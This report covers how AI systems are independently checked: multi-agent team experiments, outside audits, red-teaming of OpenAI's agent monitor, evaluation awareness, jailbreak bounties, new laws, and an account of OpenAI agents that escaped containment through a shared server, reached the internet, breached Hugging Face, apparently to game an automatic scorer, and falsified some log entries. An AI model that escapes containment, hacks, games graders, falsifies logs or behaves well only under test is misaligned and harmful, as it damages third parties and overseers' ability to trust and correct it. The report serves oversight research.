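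The evidence is weaker for the recommender, where the same behaviours explained 16% of the gap, a result that could be due to chance. The researchers also didn't assign the behaviours at random, so something else may have caused both the neglect and the low scores. The project manager had given each programmer one part of the job, and the agents tended to stick to their parts. They weren't avoiding a personal burden, as people do in the volunteer's dilemma. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that people often want an agent to stick to its task, because one that goes beyond it can be dangerous.

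They then tried several remedies. The table shows the average change in safety score compared with an ordinary team.

| Change | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | +13 points, could be chance | +4 points |
| Written safety specification | +15 points | +5 points |
| Named safety lead | +26 points | +2 points, could be chance |
| Specification and safety lead | +32 points | +9 points |
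| One agent instead of a team | +24 points | +12 points |

The safety lead was a programmer responsible for the whole system and allowed to change anyone's code. Appointing one made sepsis teams more likely to test their program and fix it. The specification, which the project manager wrote before dividing up the work, didn't have that effect, but it seems to have made the agents more cautious. Using both was the most reliable remedy.

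Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. On the sepsis job, telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for the whole system's safety didn't help either. Having them report concerns to the project manager, who could read the code but not edit it, also didn't help.

The agents were cooperative and came from one developer's model family, so the size of the effects is weak evidence about audit firms. But audit contracts can divide responsibility in a similar way. A developer might hire one firm to test a model's knowledge of biological weapons, another to test its hacking ability and a third to examine its data protection. All three could do their jobs properly without anyone checking how the model behaves once a customer connects it to other software. Naming one firm to answer for the whole system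 would be a sensible precaution, if it could see everything the others could.

### Agents that serve different users

The agents in those teams had the same goals, which is often not true of independent checkers or of AI agents used by different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared groups in which each user had a separate agent to groups in which a single agent, the coordinator, served everyone. It used 77 scenarios in four simulated settings, with up to five models from three companies.

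In each setting, users needed something scarce. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the settings. The first two rows show the value achieved as a share of the best possible. The third shows how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient they displaced got a new one.

| Setting | One agent for everyone | One agent per user, able to send messages |
|---|---|---|
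| Researchers sharing a computing budget | 64% | 30% |
| Programmers sharing test machines before a deadline | 92% | 81% |
| Patients sharing a full clinic calendar | 84% | 71% |

In the fourth setting, groups shared a food order or a travel booking, and one user made a special request. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

Larger groups were often less active. In the computing setting, 66% of Claude Sonnet 5 agents acted in groups of four, compared with 10% in groups of sixteen, an average of 2.6 active agents per small group and 1.6 per large one. The scenarios also differed between group sizes, so size may not be the only cause. Adding a lead agent with no user of its own improved the results at every size.

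Having the facts wasn't always enough either. In some clinic scenarios, the details that made a case urgent arrived over several calls. For 80% of the patients that Opus 5 groups failed in these scenarios, at least one agent had all the details by the end. A package that included instructions to book urgent patients the same day, instead of offering them an alternative, raised the groups' overall success rate from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's.

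This matters when many organisations use separate agents. If each of the 200 hospitals had an agent watching its AI scribe, every agent could serve its own hospital well while nobody connected the reports. Paliskara and colleagues warn that a lead won't always be available, because many such systems arise without anyone designing them.

However, the experiment doesn't show that one checker is better than many, because the agents were sharing out resources, not looking for faults, and the coordinator started with every user's request. Paliskara and colleagues also didn't test what happens when the coordinator has a serious fault, which is the main reason to want independent checkers. Their results are better evidence for having someone collect and rank the checkers' reports.

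They also found that agents didn't always read the warnings they were sent. In the food and travel setting, the agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the special request, but in a third to a half of cases it hadn't read the message before ordering. Giving one lead agent sole control of the checkout worked no better than rerunning the failed cases, which fixed 46% of them for Opus 5. Blocking the checkout until the agent had read all its messages fixed 73%. An AI developer could adopt a similar rule and not release a model until a named person had read and answered every open warning from outsiders.

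## What outside inspections of AI systems have found and changed

Outsiders inspect AI systems on very different terms. A developer may invite an auditor to examine unreleased models, a government may test a model before its public release, and anyone with an account can test a product without asking. These terms limit what inspectors can find and whom they may tell, and determine whether anyone has to act on a bad finding.

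| Inspection | Who chooses the inspector | What the inspector may see | Who may hold findings back | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invited audit | The developer | What the contract lists, sometimes including training records and unreleased models | The developer, within agreed limits | Whatever the developer decides, unless a contract or law adds a duty |
| Voluntary government test | The government, once the developer agrees | Models before release, sometimes with safeguards switched off | Both sides | Whatever the developer decides |
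| European Commission evaluation | The Commission | The model, through an interface or its source code | The Commission, which must protect trade secrets | The Commission can demand changes, restrict sales or impose a fine |
| Bounty | The developer, which sets the entry rules | Usually the product as a customer sees it | The developer, if entrants sign a confidentiality agreement | A payment to the finder, and whatever the developer decides |
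| Uninvited research | The researcher | What any customer can see | Nobody, though the threat of a lawsuit can silence people | Public pressure, if the researcher publishes |

### Face-analysis products before and after publicity

Some of the best evidence that an inspection changed products is several years old and comes from uninvited researchers. In 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. They used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three products were wrong on fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men, but on 21% to 35% of darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru published the results and named the companies in February 2018.

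In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the first audit's test on the same photographs and added products from Amazon and Kairos (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019).

| Product | Named in the first audit | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Errors on darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii's Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
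| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the first audit. Amazon and Kairos could have read the same published results and tested their own products, but six months after publication their error rates were about as high as the named companies' had been at the start. Companies seem to fix a fault when the public connects it with them, and to pay much less attention when the public connects it with a competitor.

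The comparison has some weaknesses. The comparison group was only two companies, Amazon and Kairos, and nobody measured their products in 2017, so they may have improved from an even worse start. The named companies also knew what kind of photograph the researchers used, so some of their improvement may not carry over to other pictures. Amazon objected that the researchers had tested an outdated version of its product.

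The fault was also unusually easy to confirm. Anyone with labelled photographs could run them through the product and count the errors, just as engineers in Gujarat could return to the same chimney. But many of the faults people worry about in current AI models arise during training or inside the company, where an outsider with a customer's account can't observe them.

### Invited auditors at OpenAI

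In 2026 OpenAI let two outside researchers try to defeat the system it uses to watch its own AI agents. One came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the other from Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may not be trustworthy. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) covers the system as it stood on July 21. The researchers had three weeks of deep access and found several ways an agent could avoid monitoring. They also found that when they began, OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model is trained by attempting tasks and receiving rewards for doing them well.

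OpenAI wrote in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) that it now monitors every such run, and every evaluation, of models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra. Reuters reported in *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* (2026) that OpenAI also said it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but that METR had not evaluated that claim.

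This is good evidence for redundancy. OpenAI's engineers built the system and had good reason to look for holes in it, yet two outsiders found new ones in three weeks. The evidence that the inspection improved the system is weaker, because OpenAI might have extended its monitoring anyway and METR hasn't confirmed the patches. The public also didn't learn about the system until late October, though agents had been working under it in July.

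On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a larger arrangement with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. An embedded assessor works inside the company, with access to some of the material its own researchers use.

Six people from Apollo will spend four months looking for signs that OpenAI's models try to subvert the methods that keep them under control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine what behaviour training rewards, what behaviour hard tests elicit, what the models have done in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without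 doing the task as intended. METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. METR can sample checkpoints (saved versions of the model from different points in training) and read the monitoring records.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for letting assessors inside AI companies because testing only the finished model comes too late. Its example is the break-in at Hugging Face, which no inspection of a finished product could have prevented because the agents responsible were still in internal testing. Apollo adds that many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, for instance on whether its monitors cover every use. Apollo would benefit if developers accepted this argument, but the METR review supports it. An auditor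 with only a finished model would never have learned that OpenAI had left training runs unmonitored.

The terms of publication are more contentious. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), sets out Apollo's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish the finding some other way. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

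The rule about employees lets OpenAI hold back much of the evidence that Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, considers most useful. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Chiodo, who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. He thinks that auditors "need access to people, primarily", and that an auditor with a million documents gets no further than one with none. Apollo's right to report a refusal gives OpenAI a reason to attest, since readers will suspect that an unexplained refusal hides a serious problem. But this works only if refusals are rare, because readers will learn little from any one refusal if OpenAI's lawyers decline routinely.

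Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors and is glad that OpenAI ran the pilot voluntarily. But he points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees, and that the assessors have less. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's access and that Apollo might be unable to reach a definite answer. Apollo had not finished its work by then, so it is too early to judge what the pilot will find.

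Anthropic has promised access to outside evaluators, who would have the right to publish their findings. Anthropic would keep the right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable. Chiodo told Krywko that a company that reserves a right to redact in its first proposal has already failed on safety.

That seems too strong, since an auditor who published the details of an unpatched hole in a monitoring system would help anyone who wanted to exploit it. METR's review came out after OpenAI had worked on repairs, and readers could still learn that the system had been weak. A better safeguard would be to let someone other than the developer settle disputes over redaction. OpenAI's protocols for the pilot include a procedure for resolving disputes, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and cooling-off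 periods.

### Four levels of assurance

A company can announce that it has passed an independent audit whether it let the auditor try its chatbot for a week or opened its training records for a year. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to help readers tell such audits apart. At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust.

- AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of a particular system, in which the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. Brundage and colleagues considered this the peak of practice in January 2026 and recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI generally.
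- AAL-2 gives the auditor more non-public information, makes her less dependent on the company's statements, and extends the audit to the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- AAL-3 goes further in the same direction, with fewer assumptions and a fuller view of the company's systems, decisions and risks.
- AAL-4 is continuous verification thorough enough for the auditor to rule out any significant deception by the company.

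Brundage and colleagues think that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, either technically or organisationally.

If a developer claims that it monitors all its agents, an auditor at AAL-1 might test the monitor the company shows her and confirm that it works. At AAL-2, she might also interview engineers and compare the monitor's records with the company's computing use, and so discover agents that the monitor doesn't cover. At AAL-4, she would have to be sure that the company had not hidden other agents, along with the records of the computers they run on. Nobody yet has a good way to do this for a large developer.

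Brundage and colleagues see gaps in current practice, mostly in access and control. Most outside assessors work from public information and public products. Developers that grant more access usually do so through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. These developers can also influence the timing, scope and publication of the results, so readers can't easily tell whether someone softened or withheld a bad finding. Assessors tend to examine one model in isolation, although harm can also come from a model the company uses only internally, or from poor security. An accurate report can become misleading within days or weeks if the developer changes the model or the software around it. Brundage and colleagues want each audit to state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and to lapse when those conditions change.

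Some of the co-authors work for organisations that evaluate or certify AI systems, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, or for a company that insures them. They know the problems well, and the paper's criticism of existing audits is more persuasive because METR and Apollo produce some of the best ones. They also stand to gain from a larger market for audits, so the forecast that audits would lead companies to invest in and adopt AI more confidently deserves more caution.

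The November pilots at OpenAI seem to go beyond AAL-1, since the assessors can examine training and internal use. But they don't clearly reach AAL-2, because each group has a narrow subject and Apollo often depends on a formal statement from the company for anything that only employees know.

### Government testers

A developer can't replace a government evaluator with a more lenient competitor, as it can a private auditor, but it can decline to take part when testing is voluntary. In May 2026, the US government reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate new models before release, according to The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026). These built on agreements from Joe Biden's presidency. In June, Donald Trump ordered officials to write a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models by August 1. They finished on time, but on the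 day they were due to brief the companies, the White House would not say whether it would ever make the framework public, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Outsiders can't tell whether a developer has ignored a bad result if they don't know what counts as one.

Private testing can still get faults fixed. OpenAI described an example in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025). The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, found two security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Each looked harmless because of other protections. But when the testers combined them with a method for hijacking AI agents, about half of their attempts to take control of the agent's computer succeeded. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

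The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and sent the company more than a dozen detailed reports. Its testers could see unreleased versions of the safeguards and had OpenAI switch some of them off so they could attack the remaining ones separately. Some of the reports led to changes in engineering or policy.

This account comes from OpenAI, and a company is more likely to publicise a fault it fixed in a day than one it left unfixed. Still, the vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent are a good example of what a second checker can add. OpenAI's engineers had reason to think that each protection backed up the others, but the outsiders showed that an attacker could defeat them together.

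Neither government body could have ordered OpenAI to make these repairs. When Britain set up its institute in 2023, the government said the institute was not a regulator and its tests would not certify any system as safe. Developers probably give the institute such deep access because it is not a regulator. A company might show much less to a tester who could fine it.

### When a model suspects a test

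All these inspectors depend on the model behaving in a test roughly as it would in ordinary use, but a model that recognises tests may behave differently. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that even without this problem, it is notoriously hard to build an evaluation that reliably measures what the assessor wants to know.

The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in one of its tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model acts as its developers intend. OpenAI researchers write that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of such tests.

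Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 tests and the model never misbehaves. If the model treats the tests like ordinary work, she can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about 0.3% of similar real cases. But suppose the model considers that it might be in a test in 96% of the tests, and always behaves well when it does. Then only 40 tests are evidence of how it behaves in ordinary work, and she can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 7%.

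That assumption is pessimistic, because a model can consider that it might be in a test and still do exactly what it would have done otherwise. Transluce measured a related effect by giving models the same tasks while changing who they appeared to be talking to. Krywko reports that the differences were small on average, but that models tended to give more cautious answers, with longer and more critical reasoning, when the user appeared to be an employee of an AI company.

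But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person they were talking to, but that newer models' reasoning no longer shows this. So if the 96% fell to 10% in the next model, auditors would not know whether the problem had shrunk or just become harder to see.

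Adding auditors would help less than one might hope, because they would all be testing the same model. Under the pessimistic assumption, ten auditors who each ran 1,000 tests would have about 400 informative cases between them, whereas a single auditor would have 1,000 if the model treated every test as ordinary work. If the model silently recognised the remaining 400 tests, the ten auditors would have no informative cases. Auditors with different employers, tools and funding would all miss problems for this same reason.

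Chiodo proposes sampling what the model does when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. METR and Apollo can do some of this at OpenAI by examining training records and internal use, if the company's monitoring has recorded what happened. Steinhardt objects that sampling real interactions doesn't let anyone anticipate new problems. Real work may provide better evidence of sabotage than any test could, but only after the model has attempted it. It makes sense to use both tests and samples of real use, and to trust a clean test result less when the model has shown signs of recognising the test.

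### Testers nobody invited

Researchers who inspect an AI system uninvited need no contract with its developer, so the developer can't choose lenient inspectors or narrow the scope. Their main difficulties are limited access to the system and the risk of being punished for inspecting it.

In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that ChatGPT, when asked to repeat one word forever, would eventually stop and output text from its training data, including people's contact details. They recovered more than 10,000 passages for about $200. They told OpenAI at the end of August and waited 90 days before publishing *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), which gave the company time to respond. Such delays are common in computer security, where researchers and software companies have worked out rules for them over decades.

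*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) argued that AI had no comparable system and proposed one with three parts. Researchers would report flaws on a standard form, giving the system's version, the steps to reproduce the problem and the people it might harm. Developers would run disclosure programmes that covered many kinds of flaw, not only security holes, and would promise not to take legal action against researchers who followed the rules in good faith. A coordination centre would pass each report to every company that the flaw might affect.

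The coordination centre addresses a weakness that the face-analysis audits exposed. A fault in one company's model often exists in another's, and a trick that defeats one model's safeguards may work on several. If a researcher reports a fault only to the company whose product she tested, other companies may learn of it much later or not at all.

Promises from developers matter because the law gives researchers little certainty, and a company's terms of service may forbid the prompts that a safety test requires. In 2024 the US Copyright Office considered exempting research into the trustworthiness of AI systems from a law against bypassing technical protections. It recommended against the exemption, largely because the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' terms and practices, which an exemption would not have changed. A developer's promise can remove this obstacle more directly,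 although the developer decides who counts as acting in good faith.

Bounties (rewards for finding flaws) give outsiders some money and permission to test a system if they accept the developer's rules. Anthropic used them to test classifiers, programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reported that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype. None found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards on all the forbidden questions. But the prototype refused far too many harmless requests to be useful.

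Anthropic then opened a more practical version to the public for a week in February 2025. Of the 339 people who took part, four got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid the four $55,000 in total. The comparison shows that a clean result on a prototype guarantees little about the version a company can sell. The larger number of participants may not explain the different result, because the two systems also differed.

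A bounty doesn't always make a flaw public. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak of its safeguards on biological questions, but it chose the participants and made them sign confidentiality agreements. There are good reasons to keep a working method for extracting dangerous biological advice secret. A bounty on these terms still adds another check on the safeguards, but outsiders must rely on the company to disclose how many flaws participants found and how serious they were.

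### What the rules require

By early December 2026, several governments had introduced rules for the largest AI developers, but few of those rules required outside inspection of models.

| Rule | When it applies | Outside inspection |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Not required |
| EU AI Act, powers over general-purpose models | Since August 2, 2026 | The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts |
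| White House accord | Auditors by December 31, 2026 | An external auditor, but the commitment is voluntary |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | Not required |
| Illinois SB 315 | From the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | An independent audit every year |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. Developers must also state to what extent outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks, but they may lawfully report that none did. The RAISE Act likewise requires published frameworks, and gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report an incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). These laws help outsiders learn of failures that the developer has already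 noticed.

In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. It also has rules on auditors' access and on keeping and publishing the results, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised lawmakers on the bill.

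California and Virginia have taken steps toward regulating AI auditors. The Transparency Coalition lists two new California measures. AB 1405 sets up a state registry and bars unregistered people and companies from offering AI audits. SB 813, which failed in an earlier form, calls for a state agency to convene working groups on standards for verifiers. Virginia has ordered a study of how to license auditors, which could lead to a bill in early 2027.

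The European Commission has the strongest powers. Under the AI Act it can demand access to a general-purpose model, appoint its own experts to evaluate it, require the provider to reduce a risk, and restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. Embedded evaluators lack this authority to stop a model. The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, even if the only violation is refusing access. However, the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so the Commission may have no power over a break-in by agents in internal testing, like the one at Hugging Face.

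The White House accord covers the leading American developers but creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. He signed it on September 29 with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), under the accord each company should have controls on its models, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

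*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives the dates the companies have since agreed on. By December 31, 2026, they are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. They have until January 31, 2027, to put minimum standards for those controls in place, and they aim to hold the board committee's review by the same date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. An auditor who starts on December 31 might also have to wait a month for the standards she is supposed to judge the company against.

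Another weakness is that the accord doesn't define an independent auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, observes that two developers could both keep the commitment with audits of very different rigour. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls under review, or agree on a scope that left out the main risks. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits, and would benefit from the accreditation rules she recommends. But the problem is real. OpenAI says its November pilot fulfils its commitments under the accord, and the pilot includes both METR's search for misbehaviour that OpenAI may have missed and Goodfire's work for OpenAI's own researchers.

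### Who will audit, and who will trust them

The six companies need auditors quickly, and few people have the skills. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for each role in the development team, because it can't audit a role that none of its members understand. On that view, two researchers could examine OpenAI's monitoring system, but auditing the whole company would take a very large team. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors could subcontract or form groups of organisations, and could automate part of the work, though AI tools too much like the developer's would again create the risk of both missing the same problems.

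People who already have the skills to inspect AI systems tend to know one another. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading AI companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said he joined after the investigation had ended. METR has also recently hired someone from Anthropic. Critics also object to some evaluators' ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members often take extreme risks from AI seriously.

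METR says it takes no money from frontier developers, so it has no fee to lose by reporting honestly. It still has a reason to be lenient, because an evaluator that offends a developer may lose access and then have little to publish.

Embedding auditors in a company also creates social ties. Chiodo worries about auditors who have a badge and a desk, go to staff drinks on Fridays and become friends with the people they are supposed to criticise. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between developers and auditors, disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and new ways to pay for audits.

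Choosing auditors with no ties to the field would have drawbacks too. They might be harder to influence, but they might also be easier to mislead. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and that former employees are well placed to evaluate models. Large contractors such as Booz Allen already assess AI systems for clients, but the head of AI there said that many existing evaluations look only at performance and leave out, for example, how often a model writes insecure software.

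Elon Musk has suggested that laboratories in the United States and China review one another's models. They would have the expertise, but few would show a competitor their training records. They would probably test only one another's public products, which they can already do without an agreement.

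## Incidents that outsiders noticed first

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found that AI agents had broken into its systems, and shut them out without knowing who had sent them. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI didn't realise that its agents were responsible until July 20, a week after the attack ended.

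People at OpenAI had been seeing signs of trouble since May, so the outsider did not simply catch something the developer had missed.

### What OpenAI had already seen

According to OpenAI's technical report of August 26, an agent in training tried on May 8 to get online through a shared server from which agents installed software, because it couldn't finish a task without the internet. The attempt failed. On May 12 another agent left a note on the server asking for a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became a message board. By May 26 agents had reached the internet, and around that time a team at OpenAI saw message board activity and forbidden internet access.

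On June 27 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity inside its research environment. Responders traced it to a run of ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, and found that agents were using a server to pass messages. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. A week later the agents' activity overloaded the server and took it down. Staff who investigated on July 5 discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the server. They took it offline, replaced it with a rebuilt version that closed the known security holes, and told the software's maker about the vulnerability. Hacking tests resumed on July 7. The next day agents got online again and started a new message board.

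OpenAI writes that the leaders in charge of incident response were not aware at the time of the message board or the significance of the messages, although its responders had identified the board a week earlier. The company had the facts in separate places, much as the support staff in the hospital example filed two complaints about one drug name months apart. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The breach of Hugging Face began about 46 days after the May sighting and 14 days after the June alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warning signs that OpenAI missed and failed to act on.

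These signs are easier to interpret in hindsight. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to act like attackers, so an alert about suspicious activity is weaker evidence of a problem there than in an accounts department. OpenAI was also running many tests at once. But taking over a neighboring server was not part of the exercise, and OpenAI knew by July 5 that the agents had done it.

OpenAI now expects responders to a severe alert to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, whereas on June 27 the run continued by default. OpenAI also says its new monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach, but it made that judgement when it already understood the attack. METR later found ways around the monitoring that OpenAI was using on July 21.

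### How Hugging Face found the agents

Hugging Face noticed the attack through its own monitoring, which uses a language model to help separate real warnings from routine noise. On July 16, the company told users in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous system of AI agents had got into part of its production systems over a weekend, taken credentials and reached some internal datasets. The company said it had closed the hole, replaced the affected credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement, but didn't know which model had powered the agents.

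| Date in July 2026 | What OpenAI knew | What Hugging Face knew |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Agents had taken over one of its own servers | The main attack had not begun |
| 11 to 13 | Nothing of the attack on Hugging Face | Intruders were in its systems, and it cut off their access on the 13th |
| 16 and 17 | Hugging Face had announced an intrusion, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether it affected OpenAI's data | AI agents had attacked it, owner unknown |
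| 19 | An alert had revealed agents misbehaving in its own systems, with no visible link to Hugging Face | No change |
| 20 | Its agents held stolen Hugging Face credentials | It had already replaced two of those credentials, and an OpenAI server's name appeared in its own evidence |
| 21 | It announced that its models were responsible | The same |

Hugging Face knew about the break-in but not who was responsible. OpenAI had the culprit's files without knowing what they were. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that the companies connected their evidence after OpenAI found credentials and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. OpenAI learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the attackers had used them.

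OpenAI would probably have traced the attack by about July 20 even without Hugging Face's vigilance, because its own alert led it to the stolen credentials. But Hugging Face locked the agents out a week earlier and warned the public five days before OpenAI could have. The lockout may have prevented less than it seems, because METR's investigators found that many of the agents' runs had ended by the morning of July 12, for reasons they couldn't establish, and that the attack had lost most of its force by then.

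Another outsider had some of the evidence. The security company HiddenLayer (2026) reports that its automatic monitoring picked up two public repositories that the agents were using during the attack. HiddenLayer published its analysis on July 31, ten days after OpenAI had explained whose agents they were.

### Where the accounts differ

OpenAI detected some of its agents' activity by itself, but not the attack on Hugging Face. Its first public statement, in July, could easily be read as claiming that it had caught the attack. OpenAI (2026) described the attack there and then wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally", though it also credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on Hugging Face's systems. According to the August report, the alert of July 19 concerned agents' actions against OpenAI's own systems, which OpenAI says played no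 part in the break-in at Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) likewise reports that OpenAI admitted it saw the connection only after contacting Hugging Face about the credentials.

Sources give three dates for the companies' first conversation. OpenAI's report puts it on July 17, and Willison's notes on an OpenAI conference talk put it on July 16. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* reports that four people, including Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf, told Reuters the companies first communicated on July 20. If the earlier contact was an ordinary customer enquiry, it might never have reached Wolf, so these accounts may not conflict. Security Affairs' *Reuters: OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face for Days Before Being Detected* notes that OpenAI complained of "several inaccuracies"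 in Reuters' reporting but did not specify them.

A more important disagreement is about why the agents attacked. Hugging Face inferred that they were trying to steal the solutions to their test, and OpenAI's reports give much the same explanation. But METR and Redwood Research concluded that the agents already had a way to produce the answers, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could make those answers look honestly earned. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, calls this an elaborate cover-up. METR's version is more convincing because its investigators could read the agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face could see only their actions. If METR is right, other companies couldn't protect a website from agents like these just by keeping test solutions off it.

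The accounts also differ on whether the agents falsified records. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts OpenAI gave it. OpenAI and METR may be describing different records, but METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and had no remit to check it.

### Why Hugging Face changed models

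To work out what the agents had done, Hugging Face needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. It first used leading models that run on their providers' computers. The analysis meant submitting large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers' safety systems blocked the requests because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, made by the Chinese company Z.ai. It ran the model on its own machines and says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

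*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the summary of a later Hugging Face timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. On July 16, Hugging Face still could not say whether the agents had reached any customer data. With help from GLM 5.2, it later deciphered most of the material the agents had encrypted. It found that the only customer content they had accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with the hacking tests.

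This is good evidence for having a second supplier, but only one that doesn't share the first one's restrictions. Another hosted model with similar safety rules would probably have blocked the same requests, which makes those rules a shared cause of failure for every customer under attack. GLM 5.2 helped because Hugging Face controlled it. Running it in-house also kept the attackers' data, and the credentials it contained, inside the company.

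METR's investigators ran into the same block when they began using GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyse the incident. OpenAI removed the block for them. Only after the attack did it also admit Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders wider access. A company that needs permission during an emergency may have to wait for it, and in this case the permission might have had to come from the company whose agents were attacking.

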